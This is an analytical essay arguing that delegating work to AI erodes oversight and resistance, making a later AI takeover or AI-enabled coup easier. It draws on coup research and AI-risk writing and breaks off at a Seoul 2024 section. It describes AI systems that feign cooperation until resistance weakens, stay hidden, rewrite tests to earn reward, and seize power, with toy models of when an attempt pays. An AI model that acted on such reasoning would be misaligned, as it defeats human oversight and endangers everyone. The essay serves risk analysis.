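# Gradual loss of oversight as a precursor to sudden AI takeover

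## Coups, AI takeovers and oversight: the background

The argument that a gradual loss of oversight could make a sudden AI takeover easier rests on an analogy with coups d'état. On this view, coups succeed more easily in countries whose institutions, armed forces and expertise have already decayed. People who hand work and decisions to AI systems may be causing a similar decay, and if it went far enough, society would be less able to resist a person or an AI system that tried to seize power quickly. The argument has five premises and takes its terms from the political science of coups and the study of risks from advanced AI, two fields that rarely overlap.

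### Coups, self-coups and executive aggrandisement

A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state to remove the sitting executive. In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded Niger's presidential guard, overthrew Mohamed Bazoum, the elected president his men were supposed to protect. Tchiani accused Bazoum's government of corruption and of failing to contain jihadist insurgents. Three years later the insurgency had worsened and Tchiani was still in charge, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recounts in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

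This definition follows the one in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who arrived at it after comparing 14 earlier datasets. Each part of it rules out something that looks like a coup. The target has to be the chief executive, so Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food committed a mutiny, not a coup. The people attempting it have to come from inside the state, so Tanzania's invasion of Uganda, which drove out Idi Amin in 1979, does not count. The 1953 overthrow in Iran does count because Iranians carried it out, although they probably would not have tried without the CIA. The attempt has to be illegal, which excludes a Thai general who advised his prime minister to resign during mass protests in 2008. It also has to be visible. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because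 governments often invent them to justify repression. The attempt does not have to be violent, and most coups are bloodless.

*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) reports that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few. Civilians in government can still start one. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough support in the army.

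In a self-coup, a leader in office uses illegal means to stay there or to take far greater powers. In March 1933, the Austrian chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss used the police to stop parliament from meeting, then governed by decree. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate coups because a leader cannot unseat himself.

Executive aggrandisement is slower than a coup. An elected leader weakens the checks on the office step by step, often by lawful means. After Viktor Orbán's party won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it passed a new constitution, took control of choosing constitutional judges and filled a new media regulator with its own nominees. Parliament approved all of these changes, and no single day stands out as the point when the checks failed. In the analogy with AI, oversight would be lost gradually, as in aggrandisement, before a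 sudden seizure of power resembling a coup.

### How many coups there have been, and how many worked

Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the people behind it seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They admit that the week is "somewhat arbitrary". Judging success by whether the plotters installed the government they wanted would require knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for democracy and freedom. The seven-day rule gives a clear answer even in awkward cases. For example, the Soviet hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 counts as a failure because they kept him out of power for only three days.

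The two researchers merged the earlier datasets into 1,259 alleged coups and checked them against press archives and historical accounts. They discarded most of them, some because they could find no record of the event and others because the events turned out to be plots, rebel offensives or popular protests. The final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. They took place in 94 countries, with 169 in Africa, 145 in the Americas and 12 in Europe. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become much rarer since.

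Bringing the count up to 2026 takes some piecing together. VOA's *Coups in Africa*, a data feature by the US broadcaster Voice of America, gives Powell and Thyne's worldwide figures up to 3 October 2023: 492 attempts, 245 successful and 247 failed. The figure of "more than 490" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for US policymakers, is no more precise. At least four attempts have followed:

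- In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar removed President Andry Rajoelina during a mass youth uprising and installed a colonel.
- On 26 November 2025 officers in Guinea-Bissau took power and stopped the announcement of election results. They promised a transition of one year, and allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026) found them still ruling when the year was up.
- On 7 December 2025 soldiers in Benin declared on state television that they had taken control. The government had it back a day later.
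- On 29 August 2026 soldiers in Niger fought forces loyal to Tchiani across the capital for several hours and lost.

Adding these gives 496 attempts, 247 of them successful. This total is a minimum and may change. Powell and Thyne entered the Niger attempt only tentatively and announced "substantial revisions" to the whole dataset in the weeks after it. The total also depends on how a coup attempt is defined. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) calls the Niger event a mutiny, while Ben Hammou describes an apparent attempt to seize power. If the soldiers only wanted better treatment at the front, the event does not count as a coup attempt.

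The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition and therefore counts many more events. It lists 1,161 from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. It includes plots and self-coups, and in 2025 it added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had examined and rejected. Excluding conspiracies, its success rate is still close to Powell and Thyne's, at about 54 per cent compared with about 50 per cent.

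Roughly half of coup attempts succeed, but a typical government would not necessarily face those odds if someone tried to topple it. Plotters choose their moment, and many presumably never act because they expect to lose. The attempts also come from an unusual set of countries. Powell told VOA that coups have become "increasingly limited to the poorest countries in the world", and richer African states with strong institutions, such as Botswana and South Africa, have had no successful ones. This limits the analogy with AI, because the countries that build and use the most advanced AI are mostly rich, and few recorded attempts were against governments like theirs. The overall rate also doesn't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail.

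### AI agents, misalignment and takeover

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to produce text and computer code. The agent receives a task in ordinary language, takes a step such as running code, searching a database or sending an email, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this until the task is finished or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each reply, an agent may take thousands of actions between human checks, which is what makes it useful. Delegation means giving an AI system work or decisions that people handled before.

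A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or falls into habits, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject if they understood them. Developers cannot write their intentions directly into a model. They train it instead, adjusting it so that behaviour that scores well on some measure becomes more likely, and that measure can differ from what they intended. For example, if an agent is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests, it can earn the reward by writing correct code or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes, and training will strengthen whichever behaviour it happens upon. Misalignment differs from simple error, such as deleting a file after misreading an instruction, and from misuse, where the system does exactly what a criminal asks of it.

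In an AI takeover, AI systems would seize power against the wishes of the people meant to control them, and nobody would be able to reverse it. This has not happened, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. Even systems that didn't hate people could attempt a takeover if human control obstructed their aims and they had enough access to computers, money, communications or weapons to remove that control.

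In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. The research organisation Forethought examined this possibility at length in a 2025 report. The AI in such a coup may do exactly what its master wants. For example, drones and administrative software might take control of a capital overnight on a general's orders. This is an AI-enabled coup if the systems stand down when the general tells them to the next morning, but it becomes an AI takeover if they carry on, leaving the general as powerless as everyone else.

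Making AI systems follow instructions more reliably should lower the risk of an AI takeover, but it could make an AI-enabled coup easier, depending on whose instructions the systems follow.

AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers don't fit neatly into the coup datasets. A general who used AI to depose a president would be staging an ordinary coup, and a president who used it to dissolve parliament illegally would be staging a self-coup. But the head of an AI company who used it to seize power would fit neither category, because Powell and Thyne require the perpetrators to belong to the state. An AI takeover fits even less well, because AI systems are not members of a governing elite, even if they do government work, and they might leave the president in office as a figurehead. Researchers can therefore compare the mechanisms of coups and AI takeovers, but they can't use coup data to get a base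 rate for AI takeovers.

Some writers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power. The argument from coups treats this kind of slow loss as preparation for a sudden takeover.

### Oversight capacity and resistance

Oversight capacity is the ability of people and institutions to see what powerful actors or systems do, judge it, and stop it. Seeing takes records and access to them. Judging takes people who understand the records and have time to read them. Stopping takes authority and a practical way to manage afterwards.

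Any of these three abilities can fail while the others remain intact. A company may keep a complete log of everything its agents do, but nobody reads its millions of lines. A regulator's experts may read the log and recognise a danger but have no legal power to act. Managers may have the authority to switch a system off but delay doing so because nobody else could run the payroll. Delegation can weaken all three abilities, though probably at different speeds.

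Resistance means that people in key posts refuse orders, withhold work or fight back to defeat an attempt under way. It overlaps with the power to stop things, but an overseer who cancels a contract or withdraws an agent's access is using an ordinary power during normal business. People who resist a seizure of power may have no such authority, and they may be disobeying whoever claims to be in command. The Senegalese officers who would not back Dia in 1962 were resisting in this sense.

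Suppose the clerks in a ministry's finance office checked every invoice against the accounts for years, until the ministry gave that work to an AI agent. The clerks who understood the accounts have since retired. Their successors can open the ledger but cannot understand it, and they sign whatever the agent puts in front of them. If the agent began sending small sums to a company that does not exist, they would sign for those too. The office has lost most of its oversight capacity. Then a colonel announces on television that he has taken over the country, and he orders the office to pay the troops surrounding parliament. The clerks can see what that payment is for without understanding the ledger. Because each payment still requires a clerk's signature, they can obstruct the coup by refusing to sign.

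Conversely, a second ministry could keep its expert auditors but let payments go out without a signature. Its auditors could trace all of the colonel's money but could not block any of the payments.

The clerks in the first office were lucky that the colonel announced himself. Had the same payment been labelled a routine fuel purchase, they would have signed it, because they could refuse only an attempt they recognised. The attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset are all overt by definition, so somebody was always visibly claiming power. AI systems attempting a takeover, or people using AI to stage a coup, might have good reason to stay hidden until refusal could no longer stop them.

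## The argument from slow erosion to sudden takeover

*What failure looks like* (2019) gives one of the best-known early versions of the argument, in which AI systems behave well until nobody can stop them. Its author, Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and overpowers everybody. He thought the trouble would probably start slowly.

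### From Christiano to gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's story, machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can score quickly, and much worse at pursuing the goals they care about. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, for example, so he imagines automated police forces that hide their own failures and suppress complaints while the public feels safer. The same thing happens with companies, investors and legislators. For a while people notice the problem and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to correct without more AI, and human decisions stop having much effect on where society is heading. As in Hungary after 2010, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

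A gradual loss of oversight may end in a sudden break. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training. A system that seeks influence for its own ends also has reason to perform well, so developers could end up with such systems without being able to tell them from the rest. These systems would make themselves useful while people could still manage without them. Once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, the systems would have no more reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. It might even be bloodless. For example, a general might give an order to automated forces and get no response, and any orders he gave to fix this would have to pass through the same systems.

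Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained in a comment on *What failure looks like* that its wording would lead readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so people would face a military force they could not defeat. If he is right, people might themselves have handed AI systems some of the decisive weapons.

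Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the gradual route and gives a detailed example of it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

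She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into any household through its fridge. Civilisation still functions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out, and people who stopped trusting the news years ago can't agree on what to do. Small faults in hospital and communications software become large ones under the strain. Governments are too busy at home to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

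The damage in MISTER comes from many ordinary AI systems, each affecting its own part of society, and every shock leaves less capacity to absorb the next. A superintelligence, by contrast, would be a single source of disruption that reached everything and kept accelerating. To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the world could not recover, since the world largely did. MISTER is also a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test it.

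Nobody takes over in her scenario. Whoever launched the cyberattack ends up in the same ruins as everyone else.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power without any triggering event. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to listen to them, and it would have much less reason if it depended on taxes from AI companies instead. The pressures also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

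Even some people who worry about AI dispute this account. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a 2026 critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their leverage over the state, but doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would also lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned. If they kept it, power would rest with a small group of people, by a different route from an AI-enabled coup and probably in a less extreme form.

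Kulveit and colleagues say little about whether gradual disempowerment would make a deliberate takeover easier. One co-author, replying to a critic online, said this possibility was a large part of their own interest in the subject, but that the connection "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". The co-author added that the others might not agree with everything in the reply. Another reader pointed out that the paper cites Christiano for the view that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although half of his post describes sudden disempowerment happening.

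### Catastrophe, collapse or seizure

These writers all start from a slow loss of human control, but they differ over how it ends. For Kulveit and colleagues, the erosion is itself the catastrophe, because if people have permanently lost their influence over the economy and the state, it hardly matters whether anyone stages a coup. For Kasirzadeh, erosion ends in collapse when something breaks and a weakened society can't repair it.

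The argument from coups makes the separate claim that erosion helps an AI system or a would-be dictator deliberately seize power where a healthier society would have stopped them. The sudden half of Christiano's story comes closest to this, though he writes more about cascading breakdowns than about how anyone might fight back.

Even specialists conflate these claims. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh does, as disruptions that accumulate until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But in the scenario it uses to illustrate the definition, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live, and no separate event triggers the catastrophe.

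Each claim needs its own evidence and its own remedies. Suppose a city hands its power grid to an AI system and lays off its engineers. The danger of collapse depends on whether anybody could restart the grid after a failure, so spare parts and manual controls would help. The danger of a seizure depends on whether someone in control of the grid could use it to force the city to submit. Manual controls would reduce this danger only if the people holding them refused to cooperate. Unlike a storm, a hostile group can also choose when to strike. The residents might also lose their influence without either disaster, if the grid ran perfectly and nobody could change what it was used for.

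A society whose citizens have no influence could be hard to take over. An automated police state, for example, might ignore its citizens completely and still crush every plot against it. Evidence of gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't by itself show that a takeover has become easier.

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay about threats that damage the ability to respond to them, offers a more promising mechanism. One example is a criminal gang that gradually takes over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. The gang may damage the city's reasoning (noticing the problem and working out an answer), its implementation (carrying the answer out) or its coordination (getting people to act together). The damage usually weakens the response to other threats too. HIV, for example, kills mainly through infections that a healthy immune system would have beaten. In the argument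 from coups, delegation to AI corresponds to HIV and the takeover attempt corresponds to the infection.

The essay acknowledges that it lacks a "tight argument" for thinking that most existential risks work like this. Nearly all its examples are also cases where the spiral took hold. Many infections leave the body better at fighting the same germ next time, and a society that caught an AI system misbehaving might likewise become more careful. The comparison can't settle whether delegation is more like HIV or a cold, which is a factual question.

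### The five premises

To get from slow erosion to a sudden takeover, the argument needs five premises:

1. Attempts to seize power succeed or fail largely according to whether people in key posts resist.
2. When a society's institutions, armed forces and expertise slowly weaken, that resistance weakens too.
3. Delegating work and decisions to AI weakens the same institutions, forces and expertise.
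4. An AI takeover would have to overcome the same kind of resistance.
5. Nobody would repair the loss in time.

If all five hold, a society that keeps delegating will find a sudden takeover harder to defeat, even if nothing dramatic happens in the meantime.

The premises about resistance and weakening are claims about political history, which makes them the easiest to test. Mamadou Dia's failure in 1962 fits the first, since the officers he needed would not back him. The link between weakness and resistance is less obvious, because expertise and willingness to refuse orders don't always go together. A country might lose its best engineers and still have soldiers who won't fire on a crowd, or it might have a well-trained army that obeys whoever takes control of the defence ministry first.

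Recent support for the premise about delegation mostly concerns oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how people at AI companies review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have checked it. Reviewers faced with large amounts of fast output either approve it without much thought or pass the review to more agents. The problem should get worse as companies hand over more abstract tasks. In the recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. He also expected AI to take over part of the work of understanding a field well enough to apply AI to it.

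However, reviewers who lose oversight capacity may still be able to resist, like the clerks who could refuse to pay the colonel's troops. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what might happen if AI systems improved AI very rapidly, and warns that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power. If the clerks' jobs were automated, they could no longer block the troops' pay. The paper also says the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, for instance if it helped defenders more than attackers.

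It is less clear whether an AI takeover would have to overcome human resistance at all. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments depend heavily on assuming that AI systems could take over the world very easily and by many routes. If they could, resistance would make little difference, because even a society with excellent officials and soldiers would lose. Without that assumption, an AI system has to weigh the risks of trying, much as human plotters do. The argument from coups therefore applies only while AI systems are strong enough that a takeover is possible but weak enough that people could still stop it. No one knows how long that period might last. The premise that a takeover must overcome human resistance is easier to accept for an AI-enabled coup, at least while the person behind it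 still has to get past human soldiers and officials.

The last premise is about time, and it exposes a tension in the argument, because slow problems are usually easier to fix than fast ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment better as it unfolds and can respond to it then, whereas by the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is apparent, it may be too late. In the argument from coups, the slow problem comes before the fast one, so people would have years to repair the damage, but they would have to do it while the damage still looked like an ordinary side effect of saving money.

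*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it, so dependence on AI isn't enough. A takeover could happen while that dependence is still reversible. A country that could retrain its officials in five years would be in no danger of permanent disempowerment from delegation alone, but retraining would be too slow to help if somebody seized power tomorrow.

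Repair might come late for two reasons. *Disempowerment spirals* suggests that the point of no return typically arrives well before the worst harm, while people still have considerable power. Christiano adds that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may never be a medium-sized accident to persuade anyone that the whole arrangement is dangerous. Neither point shows that people would fail to act, but both make it risky to wait for an obvious warning.

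### A simple model of the threshold

A toy model shows how slow erosion could produce a sudden attempt. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented.

Let A be the strength of the attacker and R the strength of the resistance. The chance that an attempt succeeds is:

P = A / (A + R)

If the two sides are equally strong, the attacker wins half the time. If A is 1 and R is 9, the attacker's chance is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If years of delegation then halve the resistance to 4.5 and the attacker gets no stronger, the chance rises to 1/5.5, or about 18 per cent.

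As Carlsmith argues, a weakened society matters much less if the attacker would almost certainly have won anyway. If A were 81 instead of 1, for example, halving the resistance would raise the chance of success only from 90 to about 95 per cent.

The attacker also has to decide whether to try. Say that it gains G by winning and loses L by failing. An attempt is worth making if the expected gain, P × G, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − P) × L. Rearranging gives:

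P > L / (G + L)

If the attacker values winning at 17 and failing at −3, it needs a chance of success above 3/20, or 15 per cent, for an attempt to be worthwhile. When the resistance R is 9, its chance is only 10 per cent, so it doesn't try. Halving R to 4.5 raises its chance to 18 per cent, so it tries, and the overall risk of a takeover rises from zero to 18 per cent.

With these numbers, the attempt becomes worthwhile once R falls below about 5.7. Resistance could drop from 9 to 6, most of the way to the threshold, without provoking an attempt. A government that judged its defences by the number of attacks would see none during this decline and might conclude that delegation was safe. Coup statistics have the same limitation, because they record only actual attempts. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would fit this pattern too, since they cooperate until the odds change.

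An AI system with little to lose would attempt a takeover even against full-strength resistance. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it next month whatever it does, so it loses only 1 by failing. The threshold then falls to 1/18, or about 6 per cent, which is below its 10 per cent chance of success. The attempt would probably fail, and people would learn from it, but they would get no such warning from a system that can wait for resistance to weaken.

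Among other things, the model leaves out that delegation can change the strength of both sides at once. If an AI system replaces a guard and the attacker controls that system, the guard's strength moves to the attacker. Shifting 4.5 from R to A gives the attacker 5.5 out of 10, or a 55 per cent chance, three times as high as if that 4.5 had simply vanished. Conquerors have gained strength in a similar way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Disempowerment spirals* compared AI takeover to the campaigns of Cortés, Pizarro and Clive, who moved quickly and relied on many local allies as well as superior technology. But delegation can also help defenders. If AI tools added 6 to the weakened resistance, R would be 10.5 and the attacker's chance would fall to just under 9 per cent, lower than before any delegation.

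A single number for resistance, R, also leaves out whether the safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, the attacker succeeds one time in a thousand. If all three run on the same AI model and share its faults, one fault may defeat them all, and the attacker then succeeds one time in ten. R would have to fall a great deal to help the attacker as much as this correlated failure does.

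The attacker in the model knows its exact chance of success, which no real plotter does. About half of recorded coup attempts fail, so plotters must either accept a large risk or misjudge it. An AI system might also misjudge its chances, especially when predicting how soldiers and officials would react to an unprecedented event.

Finally, the model doesn't account for time. An attacker that expects resistance to keep falling may do better by waiting than by striking as soon as the odds are good enough, although it risks discovery in the meantime. Defenders can also use that time, and they wouldn't have to restore all the lost resistance to deter an attack. Raising R from 4.5 to 6 would recover only a third of it, but would cut the attacker's chance of success to 14 per cent, too low to justify the risk.

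## Why coups succeed or fail

The first premise is that the success of an attempt to seize power depends largely on whether people in key posts resist. The best-known recent study of this question is *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who compared coups around the world and interviewed officers who had joined or opposed them. Singh agrees that people in key posts decide the outcome, but in his account most of them try to work out which side will win rather than which side deserves to.

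### A coup as a coordination game

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with the side they took in a coup. They wanted to save themselves and their soldiers, so they backed whoever looked likely to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains why Singh rejected the two views that scholars had mostly held before him. The officers' accounts contradict the view that a coup is a violent kind of election, won by the side that more officers agree with. The other view, associated with Edward Luttwak's handbook for plotters, is that a coup is a battle won by the side with the better tactics and troops. Singh rejected it because both sides want to rule the country afterwards, so they avoid heavy fighting and usually surrender or flee once things go against them.

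Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the politics site Good Authority). An everyday example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Neither side is better in itself, but each driver needs to pick the same one as everybody else.

This would explain why plotters are so keen to capture the radio station. Singh thinks a good broadcast announces that the coup has already succeeded and that the whole army supports it, rather than dwelling on the government's crimes. The announcement may become true if enough officers believe it, which Singh calls "making a fact". In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz highlights Singh's example of Hugo Chávez, who had wide support when he tried to overthrow Venezuela's government in 1992. Singh thinks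 he failed because his side's message was garbled. The theory also fits the fact that most coups are bloodless. Singh told WNYC Studios' *breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition* that the strongest plotters hardly need violence and weak ones use it to compensate.

### One officer's choice

A captain with tanks near the presidential palace hears on the radio that the army has taken over, and he has to decide whether to join. He believes the coup will succeed with probability q. He would lose 10 units of utility if he ended up on the losing side, whichever side that is. He would also rather keep his oath to the government, so he would gain 2 units by staying loyal, whoever wins.

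If he joins, he loses 10 only if the coup fails. If he stays loyal, he gets his 2 but loses 10 if the coup succeeds. The expected payoffs are:

Join: −10(1 − q)

Stay: 2 − 10q

Joining is better when −10 + 10q is greater than 2 − 10q, which means that q must be above 0.6. If he gives the coup an even chance, joining is worth −5 and staying −3, so he stays. At 70 per cent the two figures swap, and he joins a coup he dislikes. (If his loyalty is worth 2 to him only when the government survives, staying pays 2 − 12q and he switches at 6/11, or about 55 per cent.)

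Suppose a hundred officers face the same choice. If a confident broadcast persuades them all that the coup has a 70 per cent chance of success, they all join and it succeeds. With the same army, weapons and grievances, a rumour of mutiny among the plotters could instead lower their estimate to 50 per cent, in which case they all stay loyal and the coup fails.

A country can build up or run down its resistance over time, but in a coordination game resistance can also collapse in an evening if officers change their expectations of what other officers will do. The toy model of the attacker doesn't capture this because it gives resistance a fixed strength, R. Even a country with excellent institutions might lose its defenders to a convincing bluff, although those institutions presumably make the bluff harder to believe.

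The captain's preferences still matter. By the same calculation, he would join only if the coup's chance of success exceeded one half plus the value of his loyalty divided by twice the cost of losing. If losers faced execution, raising that cost to 100, he would switch at 51 per cent, and his loyalty would hardly count. If the cost stayed at 10 and his loyalty were worth 10 or more, he would never join, even if the coup were certain to win. Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter therefore amounts to a claim that few officers feel this strongly.

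### What the record of coups supports

Singh tested his account on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021, *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*). He sorted them by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually led coups from the top, majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, led those from the middle, and captains, junior officers, sergeants and ordinary soldiers led those from the bottom. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* (Hale, 2018) reports that almost 70 per cent of coups from the top succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent from the middle and under 30 per cent from the bottom.

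A coup depends more on persuasion than on fighting, which favors generals over colonels, even though colonels have the troops. When a chief of staff announces that the army has taken over, other officers can easily believe that their colleagues will obey, whereas a sergeant who made the same announcement would have to prove it.

Albrecht and his co-authors found an even wider gap in their set of 477 coup attempts up to 2017. They divided the leaders into political insiders and outsiders instead of going by rank alone. Insiders succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts and outsiders in 29 per cent. Colonel Nasser counts as an outsider when he overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, and as an insider when he pushed aside General Naguib two years later, because by then he sat in the ruling junta.

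The gap fits Singh's theory but doesn't prove it. Generals can also order thousands of soldiers into the capital without telling them why, and they know how the government plans to defend itself. A supporter of the battle view could attribute the gap to these advantages.

Critics have found cases that fit less well. Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth took place in Ghana, and that by starting in 1950 Singh left out most European and Japanese coups. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo. The senior generals were divided, and some waverers were starting to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself, and it ended within days. Orbach takes this as evidence that ideology matters, because the officers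 believed the emperor was divine. It is also a very good example of coordination, since after the order every officer knew what the others would do. The two explanations are hard to separate here, because the emperor could coordinate the army only if soldiers already revered him.

Rabinowitz challenges Singh's emphasis on coordination with the example of Ghana in 1967. Plotters there took control of the radio and confused their opponents, much as Singh would recommend, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Loyalty seems to explain this failure better than coordination does. Singh's confidence in broadcasting may also be out of date. Turkish rebels occupied a national television station in July 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

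### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch began when the German government tried to cut its army to the 100,000 men allowed by the Treaty of Versailles. At the end of February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 right-wing volunteers under Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to allow it. On 10 March he demanded new elections and more power for himself. The government rejected his demands and removed him from his command the next day, and on the night of 12 March Ehrhardt's men marched on Berlin.

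The army was the first to refuse, when the government asked it to defend Berlin. Noske called his senior officers together in the early hours of 13 March, and nearly all of them declined. Hans von Seeckt, one of the most senior, supposedly told him that German troops do not fire on German troops, though he may never have used those words. Most of the cabinet fled by car before dawn. Ehrhardt's brigade marched in unopposed, and Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

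Kapp now held the capital but had almost nobody to run it. Senior officials in the ministries would not take his instructions. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, would not pay him without a valid signature, just as the clerks could block the colonel's payments. The trade unions and the Social Democrats called a general strike on 13 March, and by the 15th it had spread across the country. Perhaps 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost its trains, gas and most of its electricity. Kapp gave up on 17 March, and Lüttwitz followed the same day.

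This supports the premise, although the people in the key posts were not the ones it would lead us to expect. Singh thinks civilians rarely make much difference unless they can influence officers, but here the officers mostly stood aside while bank officials and railway workers resisted. The strike wasn't the only reason the coup failed, though. Several commanders in eastern Germany supported Kapp, but many others waited to see who would win, and by the end even officers in Berlin were urging Lüttwitz to go. The strike may have worked partly by showing those officers that Kapp was losing.

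### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters in Moscow already held nearly all the important posts, including Soviet vice-president, defence minister, interior minister and head of the KGB. On 18 August they sent a delegation to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea to ask him to approve a state of emergency. He refused, so they cut his telephones and kept him there. The next morning they announced that he was ill and sent hundreds of armoured vehicles into the capital.

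The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic. KGB commandos were waiting near his country house on the first morning, but they never received the order to seize him. He drove to the Russian parliament, climbed onto a tank outside and called for a general strike. That evening a major commanding a few of the tanks turned them round to protect the building. The Soviet vice-president, one of the plotters, had shaking hands at a televised press conference.

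The plotters planned to storm the parliament on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, later said they had told their commander they would not do it. General Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, held his men back. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles shortly after midnight, but the assault never began, and on the morning of the 21st the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

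Some of those stories come from men who later worked for Yeltsin and so had an incentive to say they had refused. Orbach's summary of Singh puts more weight on what the plotters believed. Yeltsin's side had far less force, but it spread exaggerated reports that officers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off the attack without testing whether they would. Expected resistance had much the same effect as actual resistance, but only because the assault needed people who might refuse. An assault that machines could carry out would not need them.

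The coup's failure is hard to explain if rank decides coups. Rabinowitz says that all the high-level officers supported it. That is slightly overstated if Grachev's account is right, but few failed plotters have started with so many advantages.

### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted a self-coup. The case is still a useful test of the premise, because a president who wants to shut a parliament needs people to obey him just as a rebel general does, and because South Korea is a rich democracy, unlike most countries with recorded coups.

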